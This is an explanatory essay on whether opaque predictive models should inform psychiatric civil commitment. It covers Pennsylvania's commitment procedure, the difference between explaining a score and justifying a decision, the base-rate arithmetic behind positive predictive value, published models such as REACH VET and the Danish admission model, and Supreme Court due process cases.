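# Should a predictive model that cannot be explained be used in psychiatric commitment and other coercive decisions?

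## What does a psychiatric commitment decide, and what does it mean that a model cannot be explained?

Civil commitment is the confinement and treatment of a person in a psychiatric facility against their will, outside criminal punishment. Every US state and many other countries allow it by law. The usual grounds in the United States are that a mental disorder makes the person a danger to themselves, a danger to other people, or unable to meet basic needs such as food and shelter (called "grave disability"). Each of these grounds involves a forecast, so the patient loses their liberty largely because of what a physician or a judge expects to happen.

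Researchers have also built statistical models that use a person's records to estimate the probability of violence, self-harm or involuntary admission. A few are points tables that a nurse could add up by hand. Others combine hundreds of variables in ways that even their builders cannot follow for an individual patient. The dispute is over whether such a model should have any part in confining someone. The same dispute arises in sentencing, parole and benefit decisions. Commitment is an unusually hard case because the decision is made quickly and confinement often begins before any judge knows about it.

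Psychiatric commitment is also common, though nobody knows exactly how common. The usual figure for the United States is 1.2 million involuntary hospitalizations a year, which Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, compare with the number of people in state and federal prisons. It is a rough extrapolation from Lee and Cohen (2021), in *Incidences of Involuntary Psychiatric Detentions in 25 U.S. States*, who found 591,402 emergency detentions in 2014 in 24 states with about half the population. Most states count detentions, not people, so a patient detained twice is counted twice. A newer count by Mustafa Karakus and colleagues found rates from 13.5 per 100,000 residents in Tennessee to 876 in Florida, according to the Maryland Foundation for Psychiatry's *Study Shows Civil Commitment Rates Vary Widely Across States*. The mean across states was about 214 per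 100,000, as Wipond reports in *America Already Has Extremely High Rates of Civil Commitment*, compared with 309 in the closest comparable figure from Lee and Cohen.

### A commitment in Pennsylvania

Each state has its own commitment procedure. Pennsylvania's is well documented because Allegheny County (Pittsburgh and its surroundings, about 1.2 million residents) keeps unusually complete records, and Emanuel and colleagues studied a decade of them. The state's law is the Mental Health Procedures Act of 1976, and people in the county call an emergency commitment a "302," after its section number.

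A commitment usually starts when a relative or neighbor calls a public hotline and describes what they saw or heard to a county official, who decides whether the account is serious enough to bring the person in. Officials certify 84% of calls. Police officers and physicians can act on their own observations without calling. Friends and family make about half of all referrals, and police make a little over a fifth. Police then take the person to a hospital emergency department, where a physician must examine them within two hours.

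The physician talks to the person and to whoever made the referral, and then decides. The physician does not need psychiatric training. A psychiatrist does the evaluation in the 42% of cases that go to the county's main psychiatric hospital, but elsewhere it may be a physician of another specialty. If the physician finds the person dangerous because of mental illness, the hospital can hold and treat them for up to 120 hours on that judgment alone. Staff can give medication without consent during the stay. The 120-hour limit is long by national standards; *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* puts the typical emergency hold at 24 to 72 hours.

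The physician must find a "clear and present danger", which the Act defines in two parts. First, within the past 30 days, the person must have inflicted or attempted serious bodily harm on someone, attempted suicide, substantially mutilated themselves or tried to, or behaved in a way that shows they could not feed, house or protect themselves without help. Threats count if the person also took steps to carry them out. Second, there must be a "reasonable probability" that the violence or self-injury will recur or, for people who cannot look after themselves, that death or serious physical harm will follow within 30 days without treatment. The Act gives no number for "reasonable". A predictive model could at most help assess the second part, because even an accurate prediction cannot establish what a person has already done.

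To keep the person longer than 120 hours, the hospital must apply to a court. The court appoints a lawyer unless the person can afford and wants their own. Within 24 hours, a judge or a mental health review officer (an official authorized by the court to run these hearings) holds an informal hearing. A physician who examined the person must explain the reasons for further confinement "in terms understandable to a layman", and the person or their lawyer may question that physician. If the judge or officer approves the extension, the written certification must include findings on why it is necessary. Later extensions require a more formal hearing, with cross-examination and a higher standard of proof.

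| Stage | Who decides | Longest period | Share of 16,630 evaluations in Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302, emergency | One physician | 120 hours | 78% held |
| Section 303, first extension | Judge or review officer | 20 days | 28.6% extended |
| Section 304, court order | Judge or review officer | 90 days | 6.3% petitioned |
| Section 305, further orders | Judge or review officer | 180 days, renewable | 0.8% petitioned |

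Hospitals ask a court to extend about half (51%) of the emergency holds, and no court ever considers the rest. The court grants 73% of the requests, so about 63% of all holds end within the first five days. A commitment can also have consequences after the stay, because officials must notify the State Police when they commit someone for inpatient treatment, under a provision tied to the state's limits on gun ownership.

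Physicians also differ in how often they commit people. Of the 424 in the study, the most reluctant committed 11% of the people they evaluated, and 46 committed everyone. Some of that variation is chance, since the average physician handled only about 39 first-time evaluations, and some reflects differences between hospitals. But when the researchers compared physicians only with colleagues at the same hospital at similar times, the standard deviation in commitment rates was still about 10 percentage points. In their *Frequently Asked Questions* on the study, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy estimate that roughly 43% of people evaluated are judgment-call cases, whom some physicians would commit and others would release, so the outcome for these patients depends partly on which physician evaluates them. This is probably the best reason to use a model at all, and the researchers call for work that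 would help physicians decide and reduce the variation between them.

The number of such decisions may well grow. Executive Order 14321, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 24, directs the Attorney General to seek the reversal of court precedents that impede commitment. It also directs the Attorney General to help states adopt "maximally flexible" standards, including for people with mental illness who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves. Federal agencies must assess whether their discretionary grants can favor states and cities that move such people into treatment. The order does not change who can lawfully be committed, which remains a matter of state law within constitutional limits. A year later, a commentary in the National Law Review concluded that the order's influence mainly came from money. New York, California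 and Oregon have separately made commitment easier, generally without paying for enough extra treatment places.

### Three sources of opacity

People call a model a "black box" for different reasons. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three, and each calls for a different remedy.

The simplest reason a model cannot be explained is secrecy. A company or an agency knows how its model works but will not disclose it. A court can fix this by ordering disclosure, or a legislature can refuse to buy models that are kept secret.

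Some people cannot understand a model because they lack the expertise. Most patients, and many of their lawyers, need an expert to explain a regression equation that a statistician would easily understand. Pennsylvania gives the patient an expert at the 90-day stage, at public expense if necessary, but the Act was not written with statisticians in mind and provides for a physician, a clinical psychologist or another expert in mental health.

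Complexity can make a model impossible to explain even after disclosure and expert help. The code may be public and a competent statistician may have read it, but she still cannot describe in usable terms how the model gets from this person's records to this score, because the score depends on thousands of small interactions that match no idea anyone has a word for. Machine learning is the usual cause, but not the only one. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of intersecting rules can be too much for a person to hold in mind, even when officials wrote every rule.

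Here, an opaque model is one that outsiders can't follow from data to score in usable terms, because it is too complex or is kept secret. A readable model, which the technical literature calls "interpretable", is one whose rules or weights a trained person can follow. A model that people can't follow only because they lack expertise is not opaque under this definition, though it can leave the patient just as badly off on the day of the hearing.

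### Three things people call an explanation

"Explanation" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks for one may want to know how the model works in general, why it gave a particular person a particular score, or what justifies the decision. A hypothetical patient shows how much these differ.

Ruth is 58 and lives alone in Pittsburgh. Her brother calls the hotline because she has eaten almost nothing for nine days. She believes someone is poisoning her food, and she has turned away the neighbor who brings her groceries. At the hospital, a computer program estimates a 0.31 probability that within three months Ruth will die by suicide or overdose or be charged with a violent crime.

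Suppose that the vendor has published everything. The program adds up the outputs of 600 small decision trees, which were fitted to the records of past patients. Anyone can download the trees and, with enough time, recompute Ruth's 0.31 by hand. Even with this full account of how the model works, her physician has no idea why her number is 0.31 and not 0.05, because her age, a lapsed prescription and two emergency visits last year each appear in hundreds of trees, in different combinations, raising the total in some and lowering it in others.

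The number also does not justify holding her, because the program forecasts different events over a different period than the Act specifies. The Act's test is whether Ruth's conduct in the past 30 days shows that she cannot feed herself without help, and whether death or serious physical harm is reasonably probable within the next 30 days if nobody treats her.

If the vendor replaced the 600 trees with a points table that gave Ruth two points for the emergency visits, one for the prescription and one for her age, everyone could see why she scores four. But the decision to confine her would be no more justified than before, because last year's emergency visits are not conduct within the past 30 days. The physician's note that she has not eaten for nine days and refuses sealed food in front of staff might well justify a hold without anyone examining either program. A justification consists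 of the reasons that make a decision right or lawful, which are different from the causes that produced a score, even when everyone can see those causes.

Knowing the causes of her score can still help Ruth. Allegheny County joins records from many agencies by comparing names, birth dates and social security numbers in a sixteen-step process, and staff review doubtful matches by hand, for instance when a parent has written their own number in place of a child's. Suppose the two emergency visits belong to another woman with a similar name. If Ruth learns that they raised her score, her lawyer can get them struck out. If she knows only that her score is 0.31, she has nothing specific to challenge. Contestability, the practical ability of the person affected to challenge a decision and the evidence behind it, depends on such details.

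Rystrøm and colleagues make a related distinction between transparency, which lets the public inspect the logic behind the exercise of authority, and explainability, which means that officials can give reasons to the people affected so that they can contest the decision. The published trees would provide much of the transparency but very little of the explainability. But this definition of explainability does not separate the reasons for a score from the reasons for a decision, and Ruth's case depends on that difference.

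### Where a score could enter

"Using a model in commitment" can mean at least five things, which differ widely in how directly the model's score affects the decision to confine someone.

- Offering help. A county scores its residents or patients and sends a caseworker to those with high scores. The person can say no.
- Prompting an evaluation. The score helps the official on the hotline decide whether police should bring someone in. Nobody has committed the person yet, but they are already in a police car.
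- Informing the clinician. The emergency physician sees the score alongside the person. A model could add real information at this point: the county's linked data cover Medicaid claims, shelter stays and criminal charges, and the officials who make decisions within each service do not ordinarily see them.
- Serving as evidence in court. At a 20-day hearing in Pennsylvania the judge or review officer may consider material that the rules of evidence would normally exclude, if they believe it reliable. An opaque score could plausibly get in that way. At the 90-day stage the patient can cross-examine witnesses, but there is no witness who can answer for 600 trees.
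- Deciding alone. The score crosses a threshold and the hold follows. Pennsylvania's procedure leaves no room for this on paper, because the Act requires a physician's examination for the first 120 hours and a judge or review officer after that.

A model's role in practice can differ from its role on paper. Rystrøm and colleagues describe an older way of classifying systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgment. A model can move from one of these roles to another without any change in the law. A tired physician with a full waiting room who signs whatever the score indicates has handed the decision to the model, even if the form records it as the physician's. The role also doesn't determine what information the physician receives. The same researchers note that a system that merely "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text.

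### Counting a model's errors

If a model's predictions cannot be explained, its defenders have to rest their case on how accurate its past predictions were, which is reported using a handful of standard measures. An example with invented numbers shows these most easily. Suppose that 1,000 people come in for evaluation and 50 of them have the predicted event within three months. This share, 5%, is the base rate. The model flags everyone whose score is above some cut-off.

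| | Event occurs | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model does not flag the person | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the event whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the event, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. If a hospital confined everyone the model flagged, about seven in ten would not have had the event. PPV matters most to a person who has been flagged, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all people who have the event. If only 10 people in 1,000 had the event, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 107 people, of whom 8 would have the event.

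Researchers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks people. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens, so that among 100 people with a score of 0.31, about 31 should have the event. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but every probability would be too low by a factor of two.

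All of these measures count a recorded event, the label, which may differ from the event that matters. Emanuel and colleagues used criminal charges for violence as their label for "danger to others". They chose charges over convictions partly because mental illness can prevent a trial. That choice is sensible, but it misses violence that nobody reports and includes charges against people who did nothing. A model that predicts charges very well might predict violence less well.

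Error counts mean little if they come from the same people whose records were used to build the model, since a flexible enough model can memorize those records. Validation means measuring the errors on other people, and external validation means doing so in another place or at another time. External validation is hard to do without for commitment, because detention rates vary so much between places. Lee and Cohen found 29 emergency detentions per 100,000 residents in Connecticut and 966 in Florida, a 33-fold difference that mental illness alone is very unlikely to explain. The people who reach an emergency evaluation in those two states presumably differ, so a model that did well on one group would have to be tested again on the other.

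## How well can models predict the dangers that justify commitment?

Predictive models in this field predict different events. Some predict harm, such as a suicide attempt or an assault. Others predict commitment itself, and at least one predicts how a judge will rule on a request to treat a patient who refuses. Only a prediction of harm bears directly on the legal question. Under Pennsylvania's Act, for example, commitment depends on what the patient is likely to do or suffer.

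A predicted commitment still gives some information about danger, since physicians are supposed to commit only people they find dangerous. But it also depends on the evaluating physician's habits, which differed widely in Allegheny County. Suppose a model gives Ruth a 60% chance of commitment. Her physician learns that his colleagues usually committed patients with records like hers. If he commits her for that reason, he copies their judgment without knowing whether they were right, and his decision is added to the data used to train the next version of the model.

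Edgcomb, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Health Record–Integrated Legal Documentation to Measure Involuntary Mental Health Detention*, analyzed the emergency visits of 3,440 children aged 10 to 17 in Los Angeles County, of whom 22% were under an involuntary hold at some point in the visit. Their model, which averages many decision trees, predicted these holds with an AUROC of 0.83. Its strongest predictors included a psychiatric complaint, a recent psychiatric hospitalization, a diagnosis of self-harm and an index of social disadvantage in the child's neighborhood. The odds of a hold were 11 times higher at the academic hospital than at the community hospital. About half of the detained children had arrived on a hold that a mental health clinician then ended. Whether a child was ever on a hold during the visit is a good label for studying disparities in detention, which was the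 researchers' aim, but it is a poor measure of danger because it counts as positive cases many children whom a clinician examined and decided not to hold.

### Predicting involuntary admission in Denmark

The most detailed of the commitment models comes from the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.3 million residents. In *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024) studied about 50,000 discharges of patients who had entered a psychiatric hospital voluntarily, and tried to predict whether each patient would return involuntarily within 180 days. Patients did so after 1,672 discharges, a little over 3%. The study excluded patients with an involuntary admission in the previous two years, because clinicians already know these patients are at risk and would soon tire of alerts about them.

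The models could draw on 1,828 predictors. Of these, 694 came from structured records such as diagnoses, medication, laboratory results and earlier uses of restraint. Another 750 measured how often particular words and two-word phrases appeared in the clinical notes. The last 384 came from a language model that turns text into a list of numbers, which capture some of its meaning but have no names a clinician would recognize.

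Perfalk and colleagues compared two kinds of model, XGBoost and elastic net. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, much like the imaginary program that scored Ruth. Elastic net is a form of regression that gives each predictor a single weight and drops predictors that add little. The researchers trained both on 85% of the data and tested them on the other 15%, with no patient in both parts. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.84 and elastic net had 0.83. Chance may have raised these figures a little, since the same models scored only 0.79 and 0.78 in repeated tests on held-back portions of the training data. The researchers acknowledge that this gap shows a high degree of uncertainty.

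The study also reported that if a hospital flagged the 5% of discharges with the highest scores, XGBoost would have a sensitivity of 39% and a PPV of 36%. In 1,000 discharges, it would flag 50. About 18 of those would be followed by an involuntary admission within 180 days, and 32 would not. The model would miss another 28 involuntary admissions.

| | Involuntary admission within 180 days | None | Total |
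|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the discharge | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Model does not flag it | 28 | 922 | 950 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

The bottom row, calculated from the published sensitivity and PPV, shows that the event was more common in the test data (about 4.6%) than in the data as a whole (a little over 3%). The higher rate raises the PPV. At the overall rate, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 28%.

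The two models had almost identical AUROCs, and elastic net was only slightly behind on sensitivity (36%) and PPV (33%). They differed more in how many distinct involuntary admissions they predicted. A patient may leave hospital several times in the six months before one such admission, and a clinic needs only one warning. With 5% of discharges flagged, XGBoost gave at least one correct warning for 36% of the involuntary admissions and elastic net for 27%. Elastic net had to flag twice as many discharges to match XGBoost. Elastic net is the simpler model, but it is still hard to interpret because it is a regression that weighs word counts and unnamed numbers from a language model.

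The lists of top predictors only partly explain the models' predictions. "Police" was among the strongest words for XGBoost, whose list gives each predictor's importance but not its direction. Perfalk and colleagues take the word as a sign of severe illness, but it could also reflect the part police play in bringing people to hospital. Elastic net does give directions. "Self-harm", "mother" and "eat" raised the predicted risk, while "looking forward to", "interest", "daughter" and "Thursday" lowered it. A psychiatrist can make sense of "looking forward to", but nobody has a good explanation for "Thursday", which the researchers list among the terms that are hard to interpret without the surrounding notes. A patient who asked why her score was low might therefore get an answer that includes a word her psychiatrist cannot explain.

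Perfalk and colleagues propose using the model for prevention. When it flags a patient, staff would offer more intensive outpatient care or a crisis plan, in which the patient sets out in advance what should happen if they become unwell. The median time between the first correct flag and the admission was 70 days for XGBoost, which leaves time for either. The researchers assessed the model's usefulness assuming that a clinic would act at a predicted risk somewhere between 2% and 20%. Acting at 2% means accepting 49 false alarms for each correct one, and acting at 20% means accepting four. Those ratios are reasonable when a false alarm leads only to a conversation about a crisis plan. Confining someone would presumably require a much higher probability, but too few patients had predicted risks above 20% for a stable check of the model's calibration in that range.

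The model has not been tested in another region, and the researchers expect it would do worse if another hospital adopted it unchanged. Its performance also tended to decline over time after training. Even a perfect version would predict involuntary admission rather than danger. Perfalk and colleagues describe involuntary admission as a measure for people who urgently need inpatient treatment but are too ill to consent, a group that only partly overlaps with dangerous patients.

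### Predicting the judge

In Quebec, the Superior Court can authorize treatment for a patient who refuses it and lacks the capacity to decide. Hudon (2025), in *A hybrid fuzzy logic–Random Forest model to predict psychiatric treatment order outcomes*, built a model to predict whether the court would grant a treatment request in full or only in part. He used 176 judgments from 2024, 53 of them for testing. The model classified 52 of the 53 correctly (98.1%), which would be remarkably high accuracy for a forecast of human decisions.

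It is not really a forecast, though, because the most influential input was the length of treatment that the court granted, which nobody knows until the judge has ruled. The second most influential was the length that the clinical team had requested, and anyone who has both numbers can often tell whether the court cut the request down. Machine-learning researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer. The reported precision (another name for PPV) of 93.3% also doesn't match the published table of right and wrong classifications, which gives either 96% or 100% depending on which outcome counts as positive.

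Hudon presents the work as exploratory and warns that the sample is small. A corrected version could help a hospital's lawyers guess how a hearing will go. It would not help the judge, who needs to know about the patient, because it would show only how other judges had ruled.

### Predicting harm on the ward

*Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIME, a model that does predict harm. It was developed with the records of 4,651 patients at Waypoint, a large psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Once a day, PRIME estimates whether staff will log an adverse event within the next 24 hours. Adverse events include self-harm, suicide attempts, violence and aggressive behavior. The model is a neural network that processes up to a week of data in sequence, including diagnoses, sleep,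 medication and earlier incidents. It is opaque because it is too complex to follow.

The researchers trained the final version on data from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 2024, when staff logged 2,106 events over about 48,000 patient-days. They report an AUROC of 0.83, but their breakdown of the results gives 0.81 for all patients together. The model predicted 30% of events overall, but only 16% among Black patients and 16% among First Nations patients. The main results do not include a PPV, so they don't show how many alarms would be false.

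Dolatabadi and colleagues compared PRIME with the DASA-IV, a seven-item checklist of behaviors such as irritability and verbal threats that the hospital's staff already use. The checklist had an AUROC of 0.61. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the checklist because it is meant to predict aggression, but the researchers tested it on every kind of adverse event, including self-harm. They also reduced its total score to two levels, at risk or not, which made it less able to rank patients. In other studies, the checklist's AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82.

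Much of PRIME's success seems to come from identifying patients who have had incidents before. About 70% of the hospital's patients had no recorded incident, while a small number had dozens. For patients with no incident in the training data, PRIME's AUROC fell to 0.62, and the checklist's was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Staff already know to be wary of patients with many recorded incidents, so they most need help with the patients who have none.

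No trial has yet tested PRIME in live care. Even if it did well there, its predictions would be about people already in hospital, under observation and usually on medication. A physician deciding on a commitment needs to know what will happen if the person goes home. The risks at home may be quite different, because a ward removes some dangers and adds others, such as living in close quarters with strangers who are also unwell.

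### Predicting suicide among veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model to predict suicide risk nationally since 2017. The program, REACH VET, scores every VA patient once a month and flags the 0.1% with the highest estimated risk of suicide in the next 30 days. Staff then review each flagged patient's treatment and contact the patient. The help is meant to be voluntary, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). The original model was a regression with 61 variables, which a statistician could follow.

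In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recomputed REACH VET's scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of about 6.3 million patients died by suicide. The model flagged 6,276 patients, of whom between three and four died by suicide, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.054%. The other 98.1% of suicides were among patients it had not flagged. The model was still far better than chance, because a flagged patient was about 19 times as likely to die by suicide as an unflagged one.

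Better statistics alone cannot make the PPV high. If a perfect model had placed all 179 patients who died that month among the 6,276 it flagged, its PPV would still have been under 3%, because the program flags about 35 people for every suicide.

The results improve when the event is more common. When Harris and colleagues also counted suicide attempts, 5.2% of flagged patients attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, but the model still missed 85.5% of these events. In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) refitted the model to predict attempts and deaths together among veterans with recent involvement in the criminal legal system, a group with one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients. The PPV rose to 12.4%, but they measured it on the records they had used for fitting, so it would probably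 be lower on new patients. They remark that suicide models, including REACH VET, are notorious for both false alarms and missed cases.

The program has shown some benefits as a way of offering help. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the program identified veterans whom other screening programs had not flagged. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, compared 173,313 people before and after the program began. Flagged patients completed more outpatient appointments, and the probability of a documented suicide attempt fell by 5%, but deaths did not fall. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and again found no association with suicide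 deaths. Their two-year estimate is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

A false alarm in this program means some staff time and an unexpected phone call. If a hospital instead confined the people the model flags, it would hold about 1,850 of them for each one who would have died by suicide within the month. Almost nobody would defend using the model that way, even though it would be just as accurate.

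The VA replaced the original model in 2025. The developers of the new model, REACH VET 2.0, report in *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* that it uses 650 predictors, combines several models, identifies more cases, and performs equitably across demographic groups. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it no longer uses race and ethnicity and now includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. The VA replaced a model that a statistician could follow with one that is much harder to follow, in a program where the flagged person can decline. According to ExecutiveGov, the VA is also preparing to analyze the sound and wording of calls to its crisis line for signs of imminent suicide risk, but that system was not yet in use when the VA published its latest inventory in January 2026.

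### Why a high AUROC can go with mostly false alarms

The arithmetic behind these results applies to any model, opaque or readable. PPV depends on three quantities:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all people whom the model flags correctly. The denominator adds the share whom it flags by mistake. When the event is rare, a flag would be a mistake for nearly everyone, so even a low error rate produces many mistaken flags.

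If an event happens to one person in 1,000, a model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% will mostly flag people who won't have it. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the event, and the model flags 50 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. The PPV is 50 out of 5,045, or about 1%, which is still about ten times the average person's risk. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.95%, so that the model wrongly flagged only one in 2,000 of the people who don't have the event.

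The AUROC does not show this problem because it compares people with and without the event as if the two groups were the same size. If a model has an AUROC of 0.83, a person with the event scores higher, on average, than 83% of the people without it and lower than the other 17%. Suppose one person in a group of 1,000 will have the event. Since 17% of the other 999 is about 170, a hospital working down the list from the highest score would, on average, pass about 170 people who would not have the event before reaching the one who would. If the group had 20 people, it would pass about three.

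*Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Birmingham, England, that predicts whether a patient will need urgent mental health services within 28 days. Its AUROC was 0.797, and at a specificity of 85% it caught 58% of crises. Since about 4% of its weekly predictions preceded a crisis, these figures imply 23 correct alarms and 144 false ones per 1,000 predictions, a PPV of about 14%. The paper notes that AUROC is the less informative measure when an event is uncommon.

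The researchers also tried the model in practice, giving four clinical teams a list of the 25 highest-scoring patients every two weeks. The teams disagreed with only 7% of the predictions and found them useful in 64% of cases, although they rated 38% of the listed patients as low risk. They planned to phone or visit about 13% of the patients because of the list. Clinicians can evidently get some use out of a list made up largely of false alarms if they are free to ignore most of it.

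The models with usable figures line up roughly as the formula would lead one to expect:

| Model and predicted event | Events per 100,000 predictions | Share of events caught | PPV | Flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish XGBoost: involuntary admission within 180 days | about 4,600 | 39% | 36% | 3 |
| Birmingham: use of crisis services within 28 days | 4,000 | 58% | about 14% | 7 |
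| REACH VET: suicide attempt or death within 30 days | 36 | 14.5% | 5.2% | 19 |
| REACH VET: death by suicide within 30 days | 3 | 1.9% | 0.054% | about 1,850 |

The Danish and Birmingham models had similar base rates but very different PPVs, mainly because the Danish researchers flagged 5% of discharges, while the Birmingham cut-off flags about 17% of predictions. A stricter cut-off usually raises the PPV but misses more of the people who will have the event.

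Another way to raise the PPV is to predict something more common. Counting suicide attempts along with deaths made REACH VET's PPV almost a hundred times higher. This change is legitimate under Pennsylvania's Act, because an attempt is one of the harms the physician must consider. Lengthening the prediction period also raises the PPV, since more people will have the event within 180 days than within 30, but it is harder to justify. A prediction about the next six months is little help in deciding whether someone needs to be in a locked ward tonight.

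A hospital could also apply a model only to people whom police or relatives have already brought in for an evaluation. Harm is presumably much more common among them than among patients in general, which would raise the PPV. But they are also harder to tell apart, because most people who are clearly low-risk are never brought in. The Danish study gives some idea of the size of this effect. When Perfalk and colleagues included patients with a recent involuntary admission, whose risk was obvious, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.91 in the checks on the training data. Without those patients it was 0.79. A model for the emergency department would have to distinguish among people who all seemed alarming enough to be brought in, so its accuracy in a general population of patients would be a poor guide to its accuracy there.

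## What reasons must the law give before it confines someone?

Even with an accurate model, a hospital would need legal authority to confine the people the model flagged. In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law. Between 1975 and 1980, the Supreme Court worked out much of what this means for psychiatric patients. None of those cases involved a statistical model, so applying them to an unexplained score requires some inference.

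### A lawful ground

Kenneth Donaldson, whose case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), spent almost 15 years in a Florida state hospital. His father thought he had delusions, and in 1957 a county judge committed him as a paranoid schizophrenic. Donaldson had never endangered anyone, and he had earned his own living for about 14 years before his commitment. A halfway house offered to take him, and a college friend asked for his release four times. The superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused each time. At trial O'Connor said he had believed that Donaldson could not adjust to life outside, but he could not recall why he had believed it.

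The Court held unanimously that mental illness alone cannot justify confinement. A state may not hold a person "without more" if they are not dangerous and can survive safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing family or friends. The Court did not decide whether a state may confine a harmless person to treat them. It said that confinement must end once the basis for it no longer exists, even if the original commitment was lawful.

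A score can therefore support confinement only if it predicts something that the law accepts as a ground. The Danish model predicts involuntary admission, which is not such a ground. The rule about ending confinement creates another difficulty. A patient's past admissions and suicide attempts stay in her records after she recovers, so a model that weights them heavily might keep her score high indefinitely. If nobody knows what drives the score, it is hard to tell whether recovery would ever lower it.

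O'Connor also argued that judges should leave the adequacy of treatment to psychiatrists. The Court disagreed and said that when treatment is the only reason offered for confining someone, judges can check whether the patient is getting any. Presumably they could also check a model's claim of danger. In Ruth's case they could do so without examining the program, because someone witnessed the nine days without food. If the score were the only sign of danger, they would have only the program to examine.

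### The standard of proof

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how strong the proof must be to commit someone indefinitely. The case concerned a man whose mother had asked a court to commit him. In most civil cases, a party wins by showing that its claim is more likely true than false. The Court found this standard too weak for commitment, but it also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to supply it. States must instead provide "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law journal article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the lower standard harms patients' health and public safety.

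The "clear and convincing" standard concerns the strength of the evidence for a risk, not the size of the risk, so Ruth's score of 0.31 does not automatically fail it. If validation showed that the model was well calibrated, the hospital would have good evidence that people with records like hers face a 31% risk. A score of 0.90 from an unvalidated model would be weak evidence. In Ruth's case, the court would still have to decide whether 31% amounts to a "reasonable probability".

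The standard of proof thus applies mostly to how well researchers have tested the model. But the court must also be satisfied that the test results apply to the person before it. Even a well-calibrated model would give Ruth an unreliable score if it used another woman's emergency visits.

The demanding standard in *Addington* applies to indefinite commitment. Short emergency holds such as Pennsylvania's require much less, and a physician is most likely to consult a model's score at that stage.

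### Written reasons and a hearing

Larry Jones was in a Nebraska prison for robbery when officials moved him to a state mental hospital. State law allowed the transfer if a physician or psychologist found that he had a mental illness the prison could not properly treat. In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), the state argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that whether he had such an illness was a medical question. The Court answered that the subtlety of psychiatric diagnosis was a reason to hold an adversary hearing. A court might apply the same reasoning to a hospital that called its predictive model too technical for a hearing.

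The trial court ordered notice, an adversary hearing before an independent decision-maker, a lawyer for prisoners who could not afford one, and a written statement of the evidence and reasons behind the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld all of these safeguards except the requirement of a lawyer. The case note *Fourteenth Amendment* explains that the prisoner was entitled to "qualified and independent assistance", which need not come from a lawyer.

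The U.S. Supreme Court has also required reasons outside psychiatry. In *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), it had already required a written statement of reasons when a prison takes away time off for good behavior. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required reasons, and some indication of the evidence, before officials cut off welfare payments. But in *Greenholtz v. Nebraska Penal Inmates* (1979), the Court held that a board refusing parole need not specify the evidence behind its refusal, partly because the prisoner was asking for a liberty he did not yet have. Ruth had her liberty until the police came, so she is closer to Jones than to a prisoner seeking parole.

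*Vitek* leaves open how detailed the reasons must be. A judge could write, "I rely on a score of 0.31, which shows that the patient is dangerous." That cites evidence and gives a reason, but Ruth could not tell from it what she had to disprove. If the judge wrote that Ruth had refused sealed food for nine days, Ruth could respond to that. A statement citing both would probably be adequate, even if nobody could explain the score.

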